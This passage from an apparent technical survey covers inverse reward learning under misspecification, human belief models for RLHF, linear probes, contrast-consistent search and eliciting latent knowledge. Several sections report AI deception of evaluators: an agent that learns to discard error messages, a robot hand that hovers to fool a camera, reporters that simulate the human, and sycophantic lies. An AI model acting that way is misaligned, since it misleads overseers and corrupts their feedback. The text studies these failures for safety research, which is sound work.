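*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a learner who is nearly right about the person can still be badly wrong about the reward. A *behavioural model* is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The learner assumes a model f, but the person follows g. The learner sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the person's true reward, and returns some reward R_h for which f(R_h) is the same policy. Skalse and Abate measure how far R_h is from R* on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated.

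Some errors in a learner's model of human behavior do no harm. A common model assumes that people choose an action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β says how reliably they pick better actions. In their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate showed that a learner with the wrong β still ranks every policy correctly, but that a model in which people always act optimally is not robust to any misspecification.

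Errors about the discount factor γ are much worse. Suppose Alice can walk from home to her office directly or through a park. Take any reward R₁ and make a second reward R₂ by adding 900 to the step from home to the park and subtracting 1,000 from the step from the park to the office. If γ = 0.9, the changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can't tell R₁ from R₂, because both predict the same behaviour. But if Alice's γ is really 0.91, the park route is worth 10 less under R₂ than under R₁, because 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10. Larger changes produce a larger gap. Skalse and Abate prove that for the usual behavioural models, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible, however small the error in the discount factor.

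The same holds for errors about the dynamics, which is Alice's problem at the bakery. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery floor, where a step to the right lands straight ahead, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with a probability of one third. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal. Someone on the slippery floor therefore behaves the same way under both rewards. But on a dry floor, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

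This seems harsher than the bound in the previous section, which does shrink as the mismatch shrinks, but the two results are about different things. The bound concerns how well the learned policies perform on the task at hand, whereas the theorem concerns how the learned reward ranks every policy, including ones that nobody demonstrated. A robot that only copies Alice may do fine, but the bound doesn't protect one that takes the inferred reward as an account of what she wants and optimises it somewhere else. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment by Skalse and Abate (2024), finds that even a learner with the right behavioural model can't guarantee that its reward will carry over to new environments.

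These are worst-case results, so a single odd pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Few people value the walk to the park at 900 and the walk out of it at −1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which making the model of the person more accurate could reduce the errors in the inferred reward.

A learner could rule out the odd rewards by considering only weighted sums of a few sensible features, such as walking time and the price of coffee. If no feature treats the step into the park specially, R₂ is no longer available. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where restricting the rewards works. If each reward in the class rewards only a single transition between states, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

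But as Skalse and Abate point out, the true reward has to be in the restricted class. Suppose Alice avoids one street because of a dog, and the learner's features are still walking time and the price of coffee. The learner can easily find weights that fit her route, perhaps by inferring that she cares a great deal about cheap coffee, but the theorems about the restricted class don't apply to her because her true reward depends on the dog. For linear rewards, requiring the true reward to be in the class is the same as assuming shared features.

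The learner also can't work out everything from behaviour. Inverse construal learns a reward and part of the behavioural model from the same paths. Skalse and Abate discuss a result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that a learner doing this in general, with a preference for explanations that are simple overall, will always face degenerate solutions that fit the data but are wrong about the person. The maze learner avoids this problem by considering only two construals.

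### Noticing that something is missing

A robot may still be able to notice that its features don't explain what a person is doing. Bobu and colleagues built their method on the parameter β from the model of noisy choice. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but this method has the robot estimate it together with the weights θ on its features. The probability of a trajectory x is proportional to e^(−βθ·Φ(x)), where θ·Φ(x) is the cost of the trajectory. They keep the length of θ at 1, because otherwise doubling θ and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged.

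Suppose there are only two trajectories, with costs of 1 and 3 under some θ. With β = 1, the robot assigns the lower-cost one a probability of 88 percent, and with β = 0 it assigns each 50 percent. If the person chooses the higher-cost one, β = 0 explains the choice better. When β = 0 is the better explanation for every θ, no weighting of the robot's features explains the choice. The robot then has low confidence in all its hypotheses, whereas a standard learner would pick the least bad one.

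The robot compares this confidence with a threshold ε and flags a problem if the most likely β is below ε for every θ. In a shared task, it can then stop and ask the person what they meant. A robot that assists someone at close quarters could instead ignore the correction and carry on, which keeps it from learning something false but means it doesn't do what the person wanted. The designer chooses ε, and no theorem establishes how often the alarm will be wrong.

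In a first experiment by Bobu and colleagues, 12 people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low under every hypothesis.

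Then they changed the starting position. Some people's paths now avoided both the body and the laptop, and from these the robot concluded with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. Other people took a shorter path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations did lower the robot's confidence. A correlated feature can hide a missing one until somebody behaves in a way that separates the two. The method also had trouble when the robot had the right feature. When the task was to keep the cup close to the table, the mathematically best path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. This made single demonstrations hard for the robot to interpret, though all 12 together pointed to the right answer.

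Corrections are harder, because the robot has to interpret a brief push while it is moving. Here the robot compares the push u with the gentlest push u* that would have changed its features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight people put on their own effort. If the squared size of the push is 5 and 4 would have been enough, the person has wasted 1. If it is 20, they have wasted 16, and the estimate is 16 times lower. Someone who pushes mostly sideways is probably not trying to bring the cup closer to the table, even if the cup does end up closer.

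Another 12 people each gave single corrections to the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their body or its angle. Afterwards, Bobu and colleagues varied which features the robot had, so that they could analyse the same push with and without the feature needed to explain it. Confidence was significantly higher for pushes that the robot could explain (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The other pushes still shifted the robot's known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things that nobody was teaching it. In one illustration, the robot knows only about distance to the table, and a person keeps trying to hold the cup upright. With a fixed β, the robot changes the weight it gives to that distance back and forth, and its path starts to oscillate. With an estimated β, it mostly leaves the weight alone.

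Bobu and colleagues expect the method to miss more cases as the robot's hypotheses become more flexible, since some hypothesis will then fit almost any single input. Only a larger and more varied set of inputs can reveal the missing feature. Some missing features produce no odd behaviour. Alice's walk to the fast-food restaurant is what someone who likes fast food would do, so the learner would not notice that anything was missing.

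When the robot does detect that a feature is missing, it needs a way to learn it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) have the robot ask the person for *feature traces*, the guided movements from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak that were already used in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. They chose traces because people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences. A single trace also provides many comparisons, since 10 states yield 45 pairs in which one state has more of the feature than the other. The robot trains a network on these comparisons, adds the new feature to its list and returns to learning the reward.

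This depends on the person knowing what is missing and being able to demonstrate it. A person can easily teach distance from a laptop by moving the arm away from it, but Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues note that a feature such as slowing down near objects may be harder to show. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method usually beat a network that learned the reward directly from raw states. The results were less clear when the teachers were novices, who taught in an online simulation because of the pandemic.

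People also have limited patience for questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (October 2026) report gains of up to 30.8 percent when the learner asks only a few questions. But their method assumes a list of candidate features, so someone still has to think of the right feature before the learner can ask about it.

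## Inferring values through a model of the human's features

A learner can also go wrong when people misjudge what a machine has done, even if they know exactly what they value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes an AI agent that runs commands on a user's computer while human evaluators see only a log of the output. The agent learns from their preferences through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). If the evaluators think that agents rarely hide errors, this one learns to discard its error messages, because a log without errors looks like success. If they tend to doubt a log with little detail, it learns to write needlessly detailed logs.

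Lang and Forré propose to learn from such feedback by modelling what the evaluators believe. They start from the evaluators' own features, then work out how closely substitute features must match them.

### The parts of a belief model

Let ξ be a course of events, such as one attempt by a robot hand to pick up a ball. A *human belief model* consists of four things:

- Ω, the *feature set*, lists the features by which the person values events.
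- λ, the ontology as defined earlier, gives the true strengths of these features, λ(ξ).
- ε, the *feature belief function*, takes ξ and returns the strengths that the evaluator believes in after watching, ε(ξ).
- V, the *space of valid rewards*, contains every list of weights the person might have. It is a linear space, so sums and multiples of lists in V are also in V.

If the person's weights are R, the true value of ξ is λ(ξ)·R. The evaluator's feedback reflects the believed value, ε(ξ)·R. The theory assumes these believed values are known, as they would be after unlimited feedback.

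In the robot's case, the features are "grasped" and "hovering in front of the ball". A real grasp is (1, 0) and hovering is (0, 1). Suppose the evaluator's weights are (10, −2), where the weight on hovering is negative because it wastes time. From the front, a hand hovering between the camera and the ball seems to be holding it. The evaluator therefore believes the features are (1, 0) in both cases and scores both videos 10. A simulated robot trained on people's judgements of short videos did learn to hover like this.

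An ordinary reward learner takes these scores at face value and infers that hovering is as good as grasping. A learner with the right belief model infers only that a grasp is worth 10, and learns nothing about the value of hovering because the evaluator has never knowingly scored it.

### What feedback leaves undetermined

To state this in general, write Λ(R) for the true values of all courses of events under the weights R, and E(R) for the believed values. Both Λ and E are linear. Suppose that R and R′ are both valid and lead to the same feedback:

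E(R) = E(R′), so E(R′ − R) = 0

The difference R′ − R therefore lies in the *kernel* of E, written ker E, which contains all the lists of weights that E turns into zeros. It also lies in V, because V is a linear space. The true values under the two lists differ by Λ(R′ − R). Conversely, anyone can add a list from ker E ∩ V to R without changing the feedback. So feedback fixes the true values up to the set

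Λ(ker E ∩ V)

and no further. With the front camera, weights (r₁, r₂) produce the believed values r₁ and r₁. The kernel consists of all lists (0, t), and Λ turns (0, t) into a change of 0 in the value of a grasp and t in the value of hovering. Since t can be any number, more videos from the front won't help.

The evaluator is now also shown a video of the hovering hand from the side. They see the gap between the fingers and the ball, believe (0, 1) and give a score of −2. This score determines r₂, so the kernel shrinks to (0, 0). The learner can then value the first hovering video at −2, although the evaluator gave it 10 and may never discover the mistake.

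Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if Λ(ker E ∩ V) contains only zero. Feedback then determines the true value of every course of events, though not necessarily the weights. For example, if Ω listed the hand's tilt in both degrees and radians, a learner could shift weight from one to the other without changing any value.

If V contains all possible weights and Ω is finite, completeness means that every true list λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of lists that the evaluator believes in on some occasion. The true value of ξ is then the same weighted sum of the evaluator's scores. This can hold even if the evaluator is always wrong. Suppose an evaluator mistakes every grasp for hovering and vice versa, and so scores grasps −2 and hovering 10. A learner that knows about the mix-up can recover the true values by swapping the two scores.

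A smaller V can also make a model complete. If the designers assume that everyone values hovering at 0, V contains only lists (t, 0), and the front camera is enough. But if an evaluator's real weights are (10, −2), the assumption is false, and the learner will value hovering at 0 with no sign of the error in the feedback.

The same can happen if the learner has the wrong ε. Suppose the side view is blurred, so the evaluator again sees a grasp and gives 10, but the learner assumes that the evaluator recognised the hovering. The learner then concludes that hovering is worth 10. No score contradicts this, and the belief model is formally complete. Completeness guarantees a unique answer, but that answer may be wrong if the model of the evaluator is wrong.

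### A substitute for the human's features

Nobody can write down all of a person's features, let alone what the person will believe about every video. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a learner can use another model in place of the human's, with its own features Ω̂, ontology λ̂, beliefs ε̂ and valid rewards V̂. This model *covers* the human's model if, for every R in V, some R̂ in V̂ yields the same true values and believed values.

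A substitute that covers the human's model and is itself complete is enough to recover the true values. The learner looks for any set of weights in V̂ that reproduces the feedback. Because the substitute covers the human's model, at least one set both reproduces the feedback and gives the true values. Since the substitute is also complete, every other set that reproduces the feedback gives the same true values, so the learner can use any of them.

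Their Theorem 3.5 gives a way to establish covering, which is a linear translation of one ontology into the other. There must be a matrix T such that, for every course of events,

λ(ξ) = Tλ̂(ξ) and ε(ξ) = Tε̂(ξ)

If such a T exists, the person's weights R become TᵀR in the substitute, where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. The values stay the same because Tλ̂(ξ)·R = λ̂(ξ)·TᵀR, and the beliefs stay the same for the same reason. The translated weights must also be in V̂, which they always are if V̂ is unrestricted.

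Suppose the substitute describes the robot by n, which is 1 when the hand is right in front of the ball, and f, which is 1 when the ball's weight rests on the fingers. A grasp is then (n, f) = (1, 1), and hovering is (1, 0). The evaluator's feature "grasped" equals f, and "hovering" equals n − f. The value 10f − 2(n − f) equals −2n + 12f, so the weights (10, −2) on the evaluator's features become (−2, 12) on n and f. A grasp is still worth −2 + 12 = 10, and hovering is still worth −2. If V̂ allowed weight only on f, the substitute could not express these values, even though the translation of the features is perfect.

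The second equation, about beliefs, is just as important. For the front view of the hovering hand, ε̂ has to be (1, 1), because the evaluator thinks the fingers are carrying the ball. If the learner instead uses what really happened, (1, 0), it will find weights that give hovering a score of 10.

Linearity also helps when evaluators are unsure. If someone thinks that a grasp and hovering are equally likely, the average list is (0.5, 0.5) and the score is 4, halfway between 10 and −2. Applying a linear map to an average gives the average of the mapped values, but a non-linear map generally doesn't, so a non-linear translation can be exact when the facts are known but wrong when they are uncertain. Suppose the motorist, who records a street's total width t and the share q that belongs to cars, thinks a street is equally likely to be 10 metres wide with q = 1 or 6 metres wide with q = 0.5. The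 expected width for cars is (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 metres, but multiplying his average t of 8 by his average q of 0.75 gives 6.

### Taking the substitute from a foundation model

Lang and Forré tentatively propose building the substitute from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data. A sparse autoencoder would split its representations into many directions, whose strengths would serve as the features Ω̂. Developers would get ε̂ by adapting the network so that its representations mimic the evaluator's beliefs, and λ̂ from the representation of what actually happened. They would fit weights to the feedback using ε̂, then apply the same weights to λ̂. In the robot example, they would learn what people like from what those people thought they saw, then use that to score what the hand actually did.

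This approach is appealing because nobody has to identify the person's features. A dictionary with millions of directions may well contain ones that combine to give most of those features, and the translation T only has to exist, since the learner never uses it. A large dictionary can also help with non-linear cases. The motorist could not express the cyclist's rating as a weighted sum of t and q, but he could if he also recorded the product tq.

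But a larger dictionary makes completeness harder to achieve. Suppose the dictionary also contains a feature l, "looks like a grasp to the camera". The evaluator believes that f and l are both present in the two front-view videos and both absent in the side view. The learner can therefore move weight from f to l without changing any believed value. In the front view of the hovering hand, though, l is present and f is not, so the true value of that video is again undetermined. The substitute covers the human's model but is no longer complete. To restore completeness, the evaluator would have to judge a case where f is present and l is not, such as a grasp that is hidden behind a screen but reported by a force sensor. The designers could also exclude l from V̂, but they would first have to find it among millions of directions and know what it means.

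Finite feedback makes this worse, since each score gives at most one equation for the weights. With a dictionary of 34 million directions, the size of the largest for Claude 3 Sonnet, 100,000 scores leave at least 33.9 million dimensions of the weights undetermined. In practice, developers would prefer small or sparse weights, but that preference also has to suit the person's values, and the theorem doesn't show that it will.

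The proposal improves on requiring identical features by requiring only a linear translation between them, but whether such a translation exists is still an empirical question. The same translation T must also work for both the facts and the beliefs. If adapting the network to mimic an evaluator also shifts the direction for "the ball rests on the fingers", weights learned on one will mean something different when applied to the other. The dictionary may also change from one training run to the next.

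Researchers disagree about how likely a good translation is. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 forum post, gives one person's estimate that most human concepts probably translate faithfully, and fairly briefly, into the ontology of a strong AI. The same personal estimate also gives the contrary view, held by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right.

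### Where the model of the evaluator comes from

Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show that an adapted network can reproduce evaluators' beliefs. Two papers from 2026 are indirectly relevant to this question, but neither tests the proposal.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train a system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers can't observe. They define an *evaluation simulator* as a system that gives the answers its evaluator would judge to be true. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system fully capable at the training objective is a simulator. Even if the mistakes are removed from the training data, training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would err in some situation outside that data and training has no way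 to prefer one fully capable system over another.

The robot hand example is a simple case of this problem. The reward function 12l − 2 fits the evaluator's scores of 10, 10 and −2 exactly, but it rewards the robot for fooling the camera.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same set of variables, and explicitly set aside mismatched ontologies. Their result therefore shows that shared features alone would not make feedback safe to learn from. Lang and Forré's proposal could avoid the impossibility because it uses internal representations as well as behaviour, and the theorem covers only training that ignores differences in those representations. But this requires developers to distinguish the representation of a fact from the representation of what an evaluator would think, which is again the distinction between f and l.

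Could developers infer the evaluator's beliefs from the feedback itself? Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a reason to doubt it. In this model, the log-odds that a person prefers one option to another are

ℓ = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the difference gets, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first option. Suppose someone chooses the first option 73 percent of the time, so ℓ is about 1. The difference could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1. It could even be −1, with β = 1 and a default of 2. Xing proves that for any set of values at all, some choice of defaults explains the data perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind can't settle the matter. Belief models have a similar problem: a score of 10 for hovering fits a deceived evaluator who likes grasps, and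 also an attentive one who likes hovering.

In a belief model with a fixed ε, each video has one believed value and log-odds are differences between these values, so the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to those of A over C. The attention model also allows log-odds that break this rule, because people may notice a difference in one pairing and overlook it in another. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the log-odds could be 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. The majority then favours the better option in each pairing, but the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first.

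Xing looked for such violations in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce was 4.2 percent of the total, measured in weighted squares, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average (p = 0.008). The misfit is statistically clear but small. It could come from pooling different people and questions, so it is stronger evidence against using one belief model for a whole crowd than against modelling each person.

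There are other reasons to expect that a single ε won't fit everyone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and two people with different expectations may form different beliefs from the same video. Labellers' preferences also depend on what they think the agent can do, according to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026). For example, someone may score a half-finished grasp highly because they expect the robot to complete it. A belief model restricted to what the video shows would misinterpret that score.

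Developers can get some of the missing information by measuring response times as well as choices. Xing reanalysed 31,854 decisions by 25 people about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Even that is very little per decision, and it comes from a perceptual task with a known right answer. A slow response can show that an evaluator found a comparison hard, but the evaluator deceived by the robot hand may have answered quickly because the grasp looked obvious.

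## What a probe establishes about a model's features

To build a belief model from a network's representations, developers must distinguish the direction for "the fingers carry the ball" from the direction for "this looks like a grasp to the camera". Researchers usually look for such directions with a *linear probe*, the simplest kind of probe. Linear probes take little compute and are often very accurate, but a high score is consistent with several different accounts of what the network represents.

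### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation in a representation h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose a representation has only two activations, 2 and −1, and a probe for "the mug is full" has weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82 percent. Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only w and b to lower the average *log loss*, which is −ln p for a full mug and −ln(1 − p) for an empty one.

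Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They used five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. They ran each statement through the language model Llama-3.3-70B and averaged the activations at one layer over the statement's tokens. They trained each probe on four fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest. The held-out examples are essential because this model has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, enough for a probe to fit almost any labels, even random ones, on a thousand training examples.

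The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored above 0.95 on new statements of the kind they were trained on.

Such a score shows that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label on examples like these. But if the full mugs in a set of photographs are usually steaming, a probe for "full" may respond to steam. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, cite Hewitt and Liang's argument that high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model already represents a property, since the probe may learn the task on its own or rely on surface cues in the text. The score also doesn't show where the probe draws its boundary. If every mug in the test photographs is either completely full or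 completely empty, two probes can both score 1 and still disagree about a mug that is a third full.

It is a further question whether the network uses what the probe reads. Ying and colleagues tested this by *steering*, which means adding a probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The direction that predicted truth across all kinds slightly reduced performance, so the most general truth direction that they could read may play no part in producing truthful answers. (Matching a whole algorithm to the network is a more demanding test of use.)

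### When no linear probe can succeed

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if at least two classes have different mean representations, where a class is all the examples with the same label. This holds for every loss that is convex in the prediction, including the log loss.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Under a convex loss, the average loss of several predictions is at least the loss of the average prediction. A linear probe outputs b + Wx for a representation x, so its average output for a class with mean μ is b + Wμ. If all classes have the same μ, they also have the same average output, so replacing every prediction with that constant can't raise the average loss.

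For the other direction, let the two classes have means μ₀ and μ₁, and let π be the share of examples labelled 1. The best constant guess is π. At that guess, the slope of the average log loss with respect to the weights is π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁). If the means differ, the slope isn't zero, so some small change in the weights lowers the loss.

A made-up lie detector shows how a concept can be fully present and still escape a linear probe. Let x be 1 if a model believes a statement and −1 if it disbelieves it. Let y be 1 if the model asserts the statement and −1 if it denies it. The model is lying when the signs differ:

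- The honest points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with mean (0, 0).
- The lies are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with mean (0, 0).

The best linear probe under the log loss gives every point a probability of 50 percent. A network with two hidden units can separate the honest points from the lies, because max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) is 0 for both honest points and 2 for both lies.

However, the more powerful probe isn't always the better choice. In this example, the model's representation contains a belief and an assertion, and the probe compares them. Its success shows that the information is in the representation, but not that the model has a feature for lying. A linear probe does less computation of its own, so its success is better evidence about the model.

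The theorem also depends on how one measures success. A linear rule that calls a point a lie whenever x − y is above 1 gets three of the four points right, which beats a constant guess on accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. Suppose every honest answer scores 0, while three of four lies score 1 and the fourth scores −3. Both groups have a mean score of 0, but a random lie outranks a random honest answer 75 percent of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.75.

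Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to remove concepts. Their method, *least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE), makes the class means equal while changing the representations as little as possible. It rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling. It leaves the four points above unchanged, because neither x nor y correlates with lying. The two-unit network can still identify the lies perfectly, and later layers of a deep network might too, since they are also non-linear.

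The guarantee covers only the label that someone chose to erase. The three videos of the robot hand show a real grasp from the front, hovering from the front and hovering from the side. Suppose the representation consists of f, whether the fingers carry the ball, and l, whether they appear to. If a developer erases l from these three videos, the value left in place of f is 0.83 for the grasp, −0.17 for hovering from the front and 0.33 for hovering from the side. A linear probe can still use these values to tell whether the fingers carry the ball, although it can no longer predict whether they appeared to the evaluator to carry it.

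Restricting the data can also change the result. Among statements that the model believes, the lies are exactly the denials, so a linear probe that uses only y classifies every answer correctly, but the same probe misclassifies every answer on statements that the model disbelieves.

### Looking for truth without labels

A probe for truth needs labels from someone who knows what is true, and people can't supply them for the questions where such a probe would be most valuable. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) propose a method that needs no labels. They use the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and expect few other features in a language model to have this kind of consistency.

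Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average representation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions. Training minimises

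[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could make the first zero by always outputting 0.5.

CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. These averages cover five models and exclude one that had trained on most of the test datasets. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS's accuracy did not fall. This suggests that CCS had found something other than what the model was about to output.

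Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can minimize the objective by detecting a property other than truth. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question contains the letter z, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. So a probe that detects the letter z reaches the lowest possible loss. A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so they also prove, for a slightly corrected loss, that any probe with intermediate outputs can be turned into one that has the same loss and gives any chosen set of answers.

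These theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. That depends on which features are prominent in the representations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of adding distracting features. They appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and ran CCS on the language model Chinchilla-70B. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many of them identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the text said what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result without representing Alice's opinion as such, by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text.

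*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair and traces the failure to an implicit assumption that knowledge is the most salient feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency conditions would be enough. Representing what various groups and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

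### Translating knowledge or predicting an answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the same ambiguity earlier, for models trained with labels. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans would let the diamond disappear while a fake image keeps the camera view normal. A predictor that forecasts that view correctly seems to contain the information that the diamond would be gone. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is to train a *reporter*, an extra output attached to the predictor, that reveals this information.

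Two very different reporters do equally well on the obvious training data, which is cases where people can tell what happened. The *direct translator* turns the predictor's internal state into human concepts. The *human simulator*, an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person, works out what that person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
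|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake image | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can be in the training data, because people would label the third one wrongly.

The translator's complexity depends on how much the predictor's ontology differs from the person's. A person may think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while the predictor records what is at each point in space. A short program can translate between these by looking up which places contain diamond. If the predictor works with atoms or with abstractions that people lack, the translator has to be longer. The simulator's complexity depends only on that of the person's model of the world. A penalty on complicated reporters therefore favours the translator when the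 ontologies are similar and may favour the simulator when they are very different.

Christiano and colleagues think penalising computation time is somewhat better, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work while a simulator has to work through the person's whole model. But the simulator might be fast enough if the training questions are easy for a human model to answer.

Each way of improving the data leaves a harder case unsolved. A trusted operator could tamper with the camera on purpose and then label the result truthfully. Those labels would rule out a reporter that copies a casual observer, but not one that draws the best conclusion any human could reach from the video. AI assistants could teach people more, but a later plan might exploit a physical effect that nobody has learned about. People could even try to adopt whatever model predicts the videos best, but that model may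 have no variable for "diamond", and it's unclear how they would label anything then.

In early 2022, a prize competition drew 197 more proposals, which the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts into families, with a counterexample for each. One proposal is that training could penalise sudden jumps in answers when the world has hardly changed. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then faster still, until it goes up between two camera frames. The simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", which the training would penalise. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small internal change that greatly changes the meaning, so the honest translator's answer jumps too.

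None of this shows that a human simulator is the likely outcome. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any case in which it fails, because they want methods that will keep working however capable models become. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on models trained to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer when the model's output was wrong, and the best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. This is encouraging evidence that the truth can be read from a model's activations even when the model outputs something else. But people knew the right answers in these experiments and had words for them, so the mismatch of ontologies that makes the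 vault example hard did not arise.

Alongside their impossibility theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and well-informed system gives true answers exactly when it is honest. Under these conditions, rewarding true answers doesn't in itself discourage honesty. They leave open what an honest answer would be if the question concerns a variable that matches nothing in the system's model of the world.

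### Truth and deception probes in new settings

A truth probe is a very small reporter whose training labels also come from people. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained only on simple statements generalized to negations and other logical transformations, and to short question answering, but that consistent truth directions appeared only in the more capable models. It also warns that these probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted human beliefs, which give the same labels on familiar facts.

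Ying and colleagues looked for cases that separate different notions of truth. Their probes transferred well among the five kinds of statement but failed on two new datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One dataset contains sycophantic lies. The model first answers a science or maths question, then a user who claims expertise and prefers a different answer asks the question again. If the model switches to the user's answer, the example counts as a lie.

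In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies. A probe that tracked only truth would score near 0 here because the labels are reversed, while one that tracked whether a statement violates the user's expectations would score near 1. The probes scored near neither value. A probe trained on this dataset and tested on the ordinary statements scored about 0.28, well below chance, much like the probe that works for believed statements and fails for disbelieved ones.

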